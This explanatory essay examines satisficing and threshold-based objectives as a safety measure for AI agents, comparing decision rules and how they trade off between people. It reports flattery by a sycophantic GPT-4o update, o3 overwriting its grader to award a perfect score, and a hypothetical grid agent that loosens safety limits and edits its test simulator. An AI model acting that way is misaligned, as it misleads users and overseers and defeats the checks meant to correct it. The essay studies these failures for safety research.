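# Satisficing objectives for artificial agents and their trade-offs between people

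## Satisficing, thresholds and why they are proposed for artificial agents

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough by a stated standard, even if a better one exists. Economists and psychologists have used the idea since the 1950s to describe how people and firms decide when they lack the time or information to find the best option. Some AI researchers have recently proposed building it into artificial agents. Such an agent would try to bring each person it affects up to a threshold of satisfaction, instead of maximizing one quantity, such as profit or total happiness. The main hope is that an agent that stops at the threshold will do less damage when its designers have described their wishes badly. But a capable agent may find reasons to keep going after it reaches the threshold, and an agent that serves many people often won't be able to satisfy all of them.

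### The aspiration level

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon described a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers come in one after another, and the seller takes the first that reaches that price. Simon called this threshold the "aspiration level", a term he borrowed from psychology. He introduced the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in a second paper in 1956.

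Simon argued that although a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, he often can't compare the two offers because he has to accept or refuse each one before he sees the next. Even when all the options are available at once, comparing them can take too much computation. Simon examined this problem in two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves ahead there are about 10²⁴ legal variations, while a player who only looks for a clearly winning line could consider fewer than 100.

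In the appendix to Simon's paper, the seller knows how likely each offer is on each future day. He can therefore calculate the acceptance price that gives him the highest sale price on average, which equals what he could expect to get by waiting. From the outside he looks just like the first seller, because both take an offer that beats a threshold, but he chose his threshold to get the most money. So you can't tell from an agent's use of a threshold whether it is trying to maximize something.

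### Utility, policies and maximisers

Decision theory describes the alternative to satisficing in terms of utility. A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. When an agent is unsure which outcome an option will lead to, it can calculate the option's *expected utility* by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses the example of a bet with equal chances of losing €10 and winning €20. If utility is equal to money, the bet has an expected value of €5, which falls to zero if the chance of losing rises to two thirds.

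A *maximiser* is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value of its objective. For an agent that acts many times, the options are usually *policies*. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent may meet. The house seller's policy, for instance, is a list of acceptance prices, one for each day.

### Why some researchers want agents that do not maximise

Simon at first thought of satisficing as second best. People do it, in his words, "because they have not the wits to maximize". *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, noting that an agent generally can't compute the best policy over all possible futures, so it settles for a course of action that looks adequate. This need to satisfice fades as agents gain computing power and skill, so anyone who wants a highly capable agent to satisfice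 needs a different reason.

Satisficing is usually proposed for artificial agents because their objectives will be wrong. Designers can't write down everything they care about, so they give the agent a *proxy*, something measurable that normally accompanies what they want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Optimizing the proxy a little also advances the real goal, but an agent that optimizes it hard finds ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal.

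A well-known case concerns user satisfaction. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened its main signal. The ratings were informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but the update gave them too much weight.

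Agents can also tamper with the measurement itself. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how OpenAI's o3 model, in one programming-contest task, replaced the code that graded its work with code that always returned a perfect score.

Some proxies fail worse than others. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses $G$ for the intended goal and $M$ for the proxy, and studies $\mathbb{E}[G \mid M>m]$, the average value of $G$ among cases where $M$ is above some level $m$. If the proxy is sound, this average rises to the highest possible value of $G$ as $m$ increases. In the weak form of Goodhart's law it stays below that value, and in the strong form it falls to the lowest possible value. A satisficer that picked at random from the options scoring above $m$ would get this same average. A moderate threshold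 is therefore better than an extreme one in the strong case, but it loses value when the proxy is sound.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to prove that maximising a proxy for the designers' preferences normally ends badly when the agent is very capable. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could patch that loophole, but they could not patch every loophole in advance. The theorem gives a minimum amount of information about the designers' real preferences that the proxy must contain for maximising it to be safe. This minimum is roughly the information needed to specify one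 safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designers would have to list. They would have to list many because most will turn out to be unattainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the list for the coding agent might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences aren't like that, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a bound of the same form for outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. It seems fair to read the result as a precise account of how maximising could go wrong, while doubting the size of the numbers.

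Their other result bears more directly on satisficing. They consider an agent that is rewarded for a higher proxy score but penalised for straying from a default policy, which is chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designers want. Under mild conditions, there is some proxy and some strength of optimisation at which the agent serves the designers better than the default policy does. A limited amount of optimisation can therefore be better than either none or too much. However, the proof limits optimisation with a penalty rather than a threshold, and it gives no way to find the right amount in practice.

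Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the point where a proxy breaks down before reaching it, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. A threshold might serve as that limit, but nobody can tell how high it can safely be set without knowing where the proxy breaks down. Stirling, Goodrich and Packard raise a related objection to Simon's aspiration levels, which they call arbitrary, because a level set too low needlessly reduces performance and one set too high may rule out every option.

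Jobst Heitzig draws the most sweeping conclusion in *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (2024), that no powerful AI agent should optimise any objective. Heitzig argues that powerful agents that do so can produce a world of very low welfare unless the objective matches welfare almost perfectly, and that nobody can specify welfare that well, as centuries of disagreement among theorists suggest. Heitzig adds that it may be impossible to stop AI systems from becoming powerful. Heitzig considers avoiding optimisation necessary for safety but nowhere near sufficient, and works on aspiration-based agents, which aim for results within a range their user has declared acceptable.

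Readers of Heitzig's post raised two objections. One was that the idea of an agent that optimises nothing is incoherent. If an agent's preferences are consistent enough that nobody can lead it through a circle of trades at a loss, then some utility function describes what it does. Heitzig replied that every program trivially "maximises" some function, such as the one that assigns 1 to whatever output the program gives and 0 to every other output. Heitzig is worried about agents or training processes that actually select behaviour by searching for the maximum of something. This reply seems right, but it leaves open whether a capable satisficer would behave any better.

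Another reader argued that the problem is competent agents whose goals differ from ours, not optimisation. On this view, a world that is 10% paperclips and otherwise full of things nobody wants is no better than one that is all paperclips. (The paperclips come from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told only to make paperclips converts all available matter into them, including people.) Heitzig answered that humanity might survive losing a tenth of the world but would not survive losing all of it. Both can be right, because stopping early limits the damage only if what the agent leaves alone is enough to live on.

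### Notation, and three decisions

Suppose an agent's actions affect $n$ people, numbered $i = 1, \dots, n$. The agent chooses a policy $\pi$ from the set $\Pi$ of policies open to it, and the policy leads to an outcome $o$, possibly with some element of chance. The *satisfaction score* $s_i(o)$ is a number for how well things go for person $i$ in that outcome. Each person has a *threshold* $t_i$ and counts as satisfied when $s_i(o) \ge t_i$. The *shortfall* is the distance still to go:

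$$d_i(o) = \max\{t_i - s_i(o),\ 0\}$$

With a threshold of 10, a person who scores 7 has a shortfall of 3. A person who scores 10 or 50 has a shortfall of zero.

Simon's 1955 paper already applied satisficing to group decisions. He gave each member a separate pay-off and a separate minimum, and called an outcome satisfactory only if every member reached their minimum. He acknowledged that such an outcome might not exist. In his account of a single decision-maker, the aspiration level drops after repeated failures until some option meets it. This is fairly harmless when a seller lowers his own asking price, but less so when an agent lowers the standard for what counts as enough for someone else.

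Anyone who writes an objective in this notation has to decide what the score measures, how the agent treats the threshold, and how the objective combines outcomes for different people.

A threshold limits how hard an agent tries to score well on a measure, but it doesn't improve the measure, so a poorly chosen measure can undermine any threshold. If OpenAI had told GPT-4o to earn a thumbs-up from 80% of users and then stop trying, flattery would still have been an easy way to reach that target.

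The instruction "reach the threshold" is also ambiguous. In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) studied an agent that repeatedly picks from slot machines with unknown average payouts. The target can apply to a machine's average payout or to each single payout. The agent can look for the best machine or for any machine above the threshold, and it can require certainty or only a chosen level of confidence. These three choices give eight different objectives. Some keep the agent testing machines indefinitely, while others let it stop after a finite number of tries. Reverdy and colleagues also proved that each of these problems is equivalent to a standard problem with a maximising objective, so an agent specified as "satisficing" may still be maximising something.

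When not everyone can reach their threshold, an agent needs a way to combine people's scores. Suppose three people each have a threshold of 10. One policy gives them scores of 30, 10 and 2, and another gives them 9, 9 and 9. An agent that counts satisfied people picks the first policy, which satisfies two people instead of none. An agent that minimises total shortfall picks the second, where the shortfalls add up to 3 instead of 8. Both agents care only about thresholds, but the first leaves one person at 2. Philosophers have argued for decades over choices of this kind in work on the ethics of sufficiency, the view that what matters morally is whether people have enough.

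The idea also has advocates in post-growth economics, which rejects the pursuit of GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want AI to meet several thresholds at once without trading one against another, so that a surplus of energy can't make up for a lack of health care. Their model is the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", which has a floor for each social need and a ceiling for each kind of environmental pressure. They argue that an AI tasked with getting humanity between those floors and ceilings is harder to imagine as a paperclip maximiser than one tasked with maximising GDP.

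Simon explained satisficing as solving a feasibility problem, that is, finding any option that meets a list of requirements. O'Neill and colleagues insist that it means more than this, but meeting all their thresholds at once is still a feasibility problem, with a longer list. They seem to also want the agent to avoid pursuing any single aim to the extreme along the way. They don't offer a decision rule that would make an agent do this, or one for cases where the floors and ceilings can't all be met at once.

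## What counts as a satisfied person and who sets the threshold

Before an agent can bring people up to a threshold, its designers have to choose what to measure. They could use reported life satisfaction, felt happiness, fulfilled preferences or met needs. Government surveys already collect the first two. The OECD (2025) distinguishes *life evaluation*, a person's considered judgement of their own life, from *affect*, how the person feels at a given moment. It separates both from conditions such as health, income and safety, which are closer to needs. A preference measure tracks how far the world matches what a person wants, whether or not this makes them happy.

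### Four measures and one patient

A woman who has high blood pressure without knowing it might rate her life 9 out of 10, be cheerful most days, and prefer not to visit a clinic. Such cases are common. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports of their health with their diagnostic test results and found that the reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease.

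An agent that uses life satisfaction or happiness as its measure will do nothing for this woman until she falls ill. It may even have a reason to withhold the diagnosis if the news would worry her enough to push her below the threshold.

A woman with an untreated illness may want to avoid the clinic and also want to see her grandchildren grow up, without knowing that these wishes conflict. A needs measure correctly counts her as unsatisfied, because her illness is treatable. But if she hears the diagnosis, understands it and refuses the tablets, her need is still unmet, and an agent that had to meet it would have to override her refusal.

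The other measures can also give different results for the same person. Someone nursing a dying parent may feel wretched most days and still judge that they are living as they should. A person with depression may be miserable yet unwilling to choose any way out, so an agent could respect all their choices without making them any happier.

### Mixing preferences and happiness

One proposal is to combine two of the measures. Let $U_p$ be a score for how well a person's preferences are met and $U_h$ a score for how much pleasure they feel. The agent then maximises

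$$U(q) = q\,U_p + (1-q)\,U_h$$

With $q$ at 5%, people would generally be happy, and the agent would follow their preferences when doing so didn't make them unhappy. At 95%, it would follow almost any preference that didn't cause great misery. These futures differ enormously, but under the proposal everything between them is adequate, because none is a disaster of the kind that could follow from maximising a randomly chosen function. This does not extend to the extremes. At $q=0$, people are happy but their preferences make no difference. At $q=1$, they might get what they want and be miserable all the time, unless their preferences include enough concern for their own happiness.

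A critic asked why $q=5\%$ isn't already too close to zero. If preferences alone were the right standard, and lowering $q$ from 1 to 5% halved how well the agent met them, the loss would be as bad as a 50% risk of existential catastrophe. The reply was that $q$ has no correct value, because human preferences are vague and partly contradictory, and that what matters is that each preference has some influence.

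Suppose an agent ranks policies by a weighted average of their preference and happiness scores. One policy scores 10 on preferences and 0 on happiness, while another scores 4 on both. With equal weights, the agent picks the first policy, by 5 to 4. An agent that went by the lower of the two scores would pick the second, and so would an agent with a threshold of 4 on each measure. The effect of the weights also depends on the scales. If the designers give happiness a weight of 5% but score it out of 1,000 while scoring preferences out of 10, its effective weight is about 84%.

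### The case against preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences, even when they serve only one person. People often can't rank two options because the values at stake have no common measure, and in those cases no single number can represent what they want. Preferences also drift, and they change as people learn, reflect or get used to what is available to them.

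An agent could aim at what a person would want if they were better informed, which would resolve the case of the undiagnosed patient. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this doesn't help when the person's values themselves change, since the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones. The agent would still need some standard for choosing between them.

What people report can also differ from what matters for the decision. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories, and some of them might still think nobody should build it. Adding up their answers gives a reasonable estimate of immediate enjoyment but a poor one of what they think is right, all things considered.

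Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose standards suited to an AI system's role. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, helps them make hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and lets their values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people and may refuse to harm them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how they would trade quality against cost.

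This is a strong argument against giving an agent a complete ranking of everything a person might want. It seems weaker against thresholds, because someone who can't say whether a career in music would be better than one in law may still be sure that either would be good enough. But a person's idea of what is good enough can change just as their preferences can, and a standard for good assistance doesn't settle how much assistance is enough.

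### Comparing scores between people

An agent that serves several people also can't use their preferences alone to compare one person's gain with another's, even if it knows those preferences perfectly. If you multiply all the numbers in a person's utility function by ten, it describes their preferences equally well. So Ann's and Ben's preferences don't determine whether a gain of 5 for Ann outweighs a gain of 3 for Ben, though a sum of their utilities depends on the answer.

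A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi is often taken to support such sums. Suppose that everyone, including the agent, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory and has the same beliefs, and that the agent prefers one option to another whenever everybody else does. Then the agent must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) explains that the same preferences can give several sets of comparable utilities, each with a different unit, so somebody still has to choose the unit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't conclude that comparison is hopeless. If Ann's refusal to wear a mask would give Ben a severe illness, his illness matters more than her inconvenience. But that judgement rests on ethics, because utility theory alone can't justify it.

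Satisfaction surveys have a similar difficulty because people use the same answer scale differently. The OECD reports a consensus among researchers that the data are still meaningful for policy. That is reassuring about averages over large groups, but less so for an agent that has to decide whether a person who answers 6 is less satisfied than another who answers 7.

A tempting solution is to rescale everyone's utilities so that they have the same variance, a measure of spread, and then add them up. A thought experiment shows how one person could take control of such an agent. Suppose the agent has $N$ options. An ordinary person likes half of them and dislikes the other half, and after rescaling to a variance of 1 the good options lie 2 points above the bad ones. Bob wants exactly one option and finds all the others equally worthless. Since nearly all his utilities are identical, the rescaling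 has to stretch the one exception a long way to produce the same variance. For Bob, the distance between his favourite and everything else becomes

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N-1}} \approx \sqrt{N}$$

With 100 options the distance is about 10, so Bob outvotes four ordinary people who would each lose 2 points. To outvote eight billion people he needs about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ options. A powerful agent would have far more. For example, it might be choosing its successor's design, and there are vastly more than $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ possible designs if they can differ in how many votes each person's representative gets. Bob would then get what he wants even if everyone else thinks it is the worst possible outcome.

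Giving everyone's utilities the same range, instead of the same variance, would remove Bob's advantage, because the gap between the best and worst options would then be equal for everyone. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* derives this rule, known as relative utilitarianism, from one choice of unit. A drawback is that the rule gives a person who hardly cares which option the agent picks as much weight as a person whose life depends on it.

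### What a yes or no leaves out

A personal threshold avoids these comparisons. Whether $s_i \ge t_i$ doesn't depend on the units, as long as the score and the threshold use the same ones. The agent only needs a yes or no from each person on whether an outcome is good enough. When the agent adds up the answers, Bob's no counts the same as anyone else's, however extreme his preference is.

An agent avoids comparing units between people only while it counts how many are satisfied. Shortfalls from the threshold have units, so an agent that adds them up must again decide how a shortfall of 3 for Ann compares with a shortfall of 3 for Ben.

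An agent that records only whether each person is satisfied, yes or no, can't tell how much anything matters to them. A patient in agony and a patient whose soup is cold may both answer no. People can also gain by exaggerating. Suppose an agent divides ten hours of nursing between two patients, each of whom would be content with four. If one claims to need six, he can get six, but if he claims to need seven, the agent can no longer satisfy both, and an agent that only counts satisfied patients has no reason to choose him over the other. With many patients, it would give up on the most demanding first, since the hours each of them uses could satisfy several others. This discourages exaggeration, but it equally disadvantages a patient who asks for more because he is sicker.

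### Common, personal and status quo thresholds

Designers could instead set one threshold for everybody or tie each person's threshold to their current situation. The table compares these approaches for three people whose scores are now 2, 6 and 14, assuming the scores are comparable.

| Threshold | Person at 2 | Person at 6 | Person at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common: 10 for everyone | 8 short | 4 short | Satisfied, with 4 to spare |
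| Personal: they ask for 5, 12 and 20 | 3 short | 6 short | 6 short |
| Status quo: each person's present score | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied, with nothing to spare |

A common threshold directs the most help to the person who has least. It needs a measure that means the same thing for everyone, so it suits food intake or blood pressure better than reported satisfaction. Whoever sets the threshold also decides what is enough for people who may disagree.

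If each person sets their own threshold, the person at 2 sets a low one, perhaps because hardship has lowered their expectations. The two better-off people then account for 12 of the 15 points of total shortfall, so an agent that looked at shortfalls would conclude that most of its work was helping them.

A status quo threshold protects people from losses, and the agent can meet it by doing nothing if things don't get worse by themselves. But it treats the person at 2 as satisfied, and it rules out taking anything from the person at 14 to help them, however small the loss and however large the benefit. A common minimum for basic needs, with personal thresholds above it, would avoid some of these faults, though the agent would have to meet two standards for each person.

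### Revising a threshold

An agent can revise a badly set threshold, as Simon's house seller does when he repeatedly fails to sell and lowers the price he will accept. In 1962 the economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten extended this idea to decisions with several goals and called the result *aspiration adaptation theory*.

In a lecture, *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (2011), Selten described a decision-maker who cares about profit and market share but has no rate for exchanging one for the other. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level for each goal on a scale with fixed steps. If no plan meets all the levels, the decision-maker lowers the level for one goal, the *retreat variable*, by a step and repeats this until some plan meets them all. If the levels are feasible, the decision-maker raises the level for the most urgent goal by a step,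 or for the next most urgent if that is impossible. The process ends when the levels are feasible and none can go higher.

People seem to behave roughly like this. In two experiments that Selten reported, participants ran a simulated monopoly or a financial institution. More than 90% of the goal systems they settled on had several goals, and participants mostly changed one aspiration level at a time, in the direction the theory predicts. In *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2011) studied the strategies that people described and the programs that nearly 100 others wrote for the same problems. The overwhelming majority used key elements of the theory, even where they could have calculated the best solution. But evidence about how people pursue their own goals gives little reason to think that an agent should treat other people's thresholds the same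 way.

*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a small AI model that chooses among actions proposed for computer systems. In one example, an operator can install an emergency fix, which scores 4 for speed and 1 for security, or quarantine the affected machine, which scores 2 for speed and 4 for security. If the operator wants at least 3 on both, neither option qualifies, so the model lowers the threshold for one goal, called the retreat variable. If that goal is speed, its threshold drops to 2 and the model quarantines the machine. If it is security, its threshold drops to 1 and the model installs the fix. The scores and starting thresholds are the same in both cases, so the choice of retreat variable alone decides the result.

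If the two scores belong to two people, the retreat variable is the score of the person whose standard the agent lowers first for the other's sake. The rule for raising aspirations causes a different problem, because an agent that follows it continues past the first acceptable result until it can't improve any goal without giving up some of another. Anyone who wants a threshold to restrain an agent would have to leave that rule out.

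Selten's theory doesn't explain where the first aspirations come from. Hegelich and colleagues have the operator supply them, along with the order of urgency, the retreat variable and a floor for each goal that the model may not lower. A security floor of 2 would rule out the emergency fix, and adding a speed floor of 3 would also rule out the quarantine, so the model would refuse both. In one set of tests, it refused in all 80 cases where every option was unacceptable. In 80 other cases that included a safe option, it never approved a dangerous one, but it still refused in 23. When the floors moved, its decisions changed correctly in all 30 pairs of cases in one test set, but in only 24 of 48 in another.

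The floors apply to the model's predicted scores, so a harmful option can still pass if the model overestimates its scores. Refusal also protects people only if they start above their floors. If a patient starts below, an agent that refuses every option leaves them there.

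## Four ways to write a threshold into a decision rule

Even when an agent serves only one person, and nobody disputes how to score that person's satisfaction or where the threshold lies, the instruction to reach the threshold is unclear, because the agent rarely knows exactly what score a policy will produce. If a policy will probably score 8 but could score 50, the agent needs a rule for deciding whether that is good enough. Researchers have proposed several such rules and call them all satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) sorts work on satisficing in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, into methods that aim at the kind it studies and methods that define the word differently.

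Let $U$ be the person's score and $t$ the threshold. Four rules cover the main proposals:

- *Average rule*: accept any policy whose expected score is at least the threshold, $\mathbb{E}[U] \ge t$.
- *Capped rule*: choose the policy with the highest expected capped score, $\mathbb{E}[\min(U,t)]$. Points above the threshold count for nothing.
- *Probability rule*: choose the policy that is most likely to reach the threshold, which means the one with the highest $P(U \ge t)$.
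- *Filter rule*: discard every policy that fails the threshold, then choose among the rest by a second criterion, such as lowest cost.

The capped score equals the threshold $t$ minus the shortfall, so an agent that follows the capped rule minimises the expected shortfall. The filter rule is incomplete until the designers decide what a policy must achieve to pass. They might require an average score of at least $t$, or a 95% chance of reaching $t$.

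### A safe option and a long shot

Let the threshold be 9. Option M gives a score of 8 for certain. Option L gives 10,000 with probability 0.001 and zero otherwise. Option S gives 20 for certain, but we can leave it out at first.

| Option | Expected score | Expected capped score | Chance of reaching 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M: 8 for certain | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| L: 10,000 with probability 0.001 | 10 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
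| S: 20 for certain | 20 | 9 | 1 |

If only M and L are available, an agent following the average rule accepts L and rejects M, even though L leaves the person with nothing 999 times out of 1,000. Under the capped rule the agent picks M, because the jackpot counts as 9 instead of 10,000. Under the probability rule it picks L, because M never reaches 9.

The average and probability rules favour L for different reasons. If the jackpot were 9 instead of 10,000, the expected score would fall to 0.009 and the average rule would exclude L. The probability rule would still select L, because it has a tiny chance of reaching the threshold and no other option has any.

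Adding S brings the rules closer to agreement. S is now the best choice under the capped and probability rules, and the average rule allows it, though it still allows L too. Under the filter rule, the result depends on the test. If a policy passes when its average is at least 9, and the second criterion is cost, the agent will take L whenever L is cheaper than S. If a policy needs a 95% chance of reaching 9, only S passes, so no policy passed before S was added.

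The long shot is a mild version of an example from a discussion of AI safety. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) described an agent whose target is an expected number of 9 paperclips. It meets this target once it is 90% sure of having made ten. A reader pointed out that a $10^{-100}$ chance of making $10^{101}$ paperclips would also meet the target, because its expected value is 10. The reader thought it more natural to cap the number of paperclips before taking the average, as the capped rule does.

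### When the average and probability rules agree

Long shots like L are unusual, and for many ordinary risks the average and probability rules are closely related. Reverdy and colleagues proved that a threshold on a slot machine's average payout and a threshold on each single payout are equivalent when payouts follow a bell curve. If a policy's score has average $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (a measure of spread), then

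$$P(U \ge t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m-t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is at most $z$. An average of exactly $t$ gives a 50% chance of reaching the threshold. To have a 95% chance, the agent needs an average about $1.64\sigma$ higher. If all policies have the same spread, the one with the highest average is also the one most likely to succeed.

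When policies differ in spread, however, the probability rule can favor one over another with the same average. With a threshold of 9, suppose two policies both average 8, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 4. The steadier policy reaches 9 about 16% of the time and the more erratic one about 40%. If both averaged 10 instead, the steadier policy would succeed 84% of the time and the erratic one only 60%. So an agent that follows the probability rule takes risks when it expects to fall short and plays safe when it expects to succeed. That may suit a team that is a goal down with a minute left, but it is a worrying way to treat a patient slightly below the threshold, because the rule ignores how far the patient falls if the gamble fails.

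The same thing happens over time when an agent adds up rewards from many actions. Suppose it has one action left and can take either 5 points for certain or a 10% chance of 9. If it already has 4 points, it should take the 5, which brings it exactly to the threshold of 9. If it has none, the 5 can't get it to the threshold, so under the probability rule it should gamble. Under the capped rule it should still take the 5, because the gamble is worth only 0.9 points on average.

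The agent therefore needs to remember its total so far. *R2L* (2025) applies the probability rule by adding the amount still needed to the agent's description of its situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods can then find the best policy. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, use a running total, which they call "stock", for a wider family of objectives. They trained a single agent to play Pong and finish with any requested score within a range.

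These methods work because the capped and probability rules are ordinary maximising objectives applied to a transformed score. This score is $\min(U,t)$ under the capped rule, while under the probability rule it is 1 if the person reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. An agent following either rule is therefore a maximiser, but points above $t$ do not increase the score it maximises.

Maximising the chance of success also doesn't make success likely, as L shows. In *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (2026), an agent tests options within a fixed budget, then tries to make the choice most likely to meet a quality threshold. Anyone who wants a particular level of confidence in that choice has to add it as a separate constraint, which turns the objective into a filter rule.

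### The filter rule and its second criterion

Engineers often use the filter rule because safety standards usually set a minimum, and engineers then choose by cost among the options that meet it. *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024) trains an agent to find the cheapest repair plan that keeps the probability of collapse below a limit. The agent gets no extra reward for making a structure safer than the limit requires. SITAlign, a method for steering a language model's answers, also follows this rule. It maximises one quality of the answers while keeping others above set thresholds.

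Extra safety usually costs money, so the cheapest acceptable plan tends to only just meet the limit. If an agent applied this rule to a person with a threshold of 9, it would normally leave them at about 9, even if 15 cost only slightly more. The designers may have meant 9 as a minimum, but the second criterion makes it the usual result.

The maintenance agent can also pass the test without being safe. Reinforcement learning normally discounts future events, so later ones count for less. If the discount is too steep, the agent can learn a policy whose discounted probability of collapse is below the limit while the real probability is above it. With a discount of 10% a year, a collapse ten years away counts about a third as much as one today.

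### Undefined behaviour

The average rule divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but it has no second criterion to determine which acceptable policy the agent will follow. Armstrong later argued that this was the real problem with satisficers.

Armstrong's example is an agent that needs an expected score of only 0.5 and can press a button to make one paperclip, which is more than enough. It could press the button and stop. It could also rewite itself as a maximiser, send out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button, or force people on the internet to invent creative ways of pressing the button and carry out the best one. Each of these plans produces the paperclip, so each is acceptable. The average rule doesn't require the agent to do the minimum necessary, although people imagine a satisficer behaving that way. Designers who want the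 agent to have little impact must add that requirement themselves.

In practice, the agent's choice will depend on how it searches. Simon's house seller takes the first good offer, so who buys the house depends on the order in which buyers arrive. A planning program that takes the first acceptable plan will likewise depend on the order in which it generates plans, and its designers may not know which plans that order favours. This seems a more realistic worry than the cream cheese example. A capable agent might well find a simple plan first, but its objective would not ensure that the plan was harmless.

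The capped and probability rules have the same gap when several policies are certain to reach the threshold. But certainty is rare, and even a tiny difference in the risk of falling short breaks the tie, so these rules nearly always direct an agent to make success a little more certain. Armstrong mentions that a maximiser with a limit on its score might obsessively count the paperclips it already has. The average rule allows an agent to stop checking, but it also allows almost any other behaviour.

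One remedy is to add a tie-breaker, but any tie-breaker that ranks the acceptable policies turns the average rule into a filter rule, whose safety then depends heavily on the ranking. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, one reader suggested that people usually want to reach their target quickly, and another replied that the agent would then be maximising speed. An agent that breaks ties by lowest cost or least effort would likewise be minimising cost or effort. An agent could instead pick at random, but then its behaviour would depend on what most of the acceptable policies are like.

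Designers could also require that the expected score never later fall below the threshold. A contributor to the same discussion observed that the agent could satisfy this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off once it reached the threshold. The expected score depends on what the agent believes, and an agent that receives no new information has no reason to lower it.

### Satisficing as a moral theory

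Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about people. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an action depends on how good its consequences are. It usually requires the best available action. This is very demanding, since the money for a cinema ticket could nearly always do more good elsewhere. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote proposed a less demanding form called *satisficing consequentialism*. On Slote's view, as described in *When Enough Is Not Enough* (Weber, 2025), people may do anything that leads to a good enough outcome, and if nothing does, they must do the best they can. This is close to the average rule, with an added clause for when nothing is good enough.

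"Good enough" can mean a fixed amount of good or a fixed share of the best available outcome. Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, finds the fixed amount very attractive when the good is subjective, like happiness. Slote's examples include a person who turns down a snack they would enjoy and one who accepts less than the highest possible offer for their home. A fixed share suits artificial agents less well. An agent that must achieve 90% of the best outcome has to estimate that outcome first, and the more powerful the agent is, the more extreme the best outcome may be.

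In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) considers several versions of the theory and argues that all of them permit people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose a score of 9 is good enough, and a person will reach 20 if left alone. The theory permits someone else to step in and reduce that person's score to 9, even if this helps nobody and takes more trouble than doing nothing. Bradley finds all these versions unacceptable and concludes that satisficers have more to prove if their theory is to remain worth considering.

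A case by the philosopher Tim Mulgan illustrates the objection. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. You can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander, Bob, so that his body falls in front of it. *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (Slater, 2023) explains that shooting Bob achieves roughly 90% of the possible good. If 90% is enough, you may shoot Bob even though you could use the sandbag instead.

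The objection carries over to artificial agents. Under the average rule, reducing a person from 20 to 9 is acceptable. Under the capped and probability rules, the agent is indifferent between the two results, because both are certain to reach the threshold. Under a filter rule that minimises cost, the agent would prefer 9 if taking away the surplus saved money. These agents place no value on points above the threshold, so they can favour or accept the reduction without being hostile to the person.

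### Replies to Bradley

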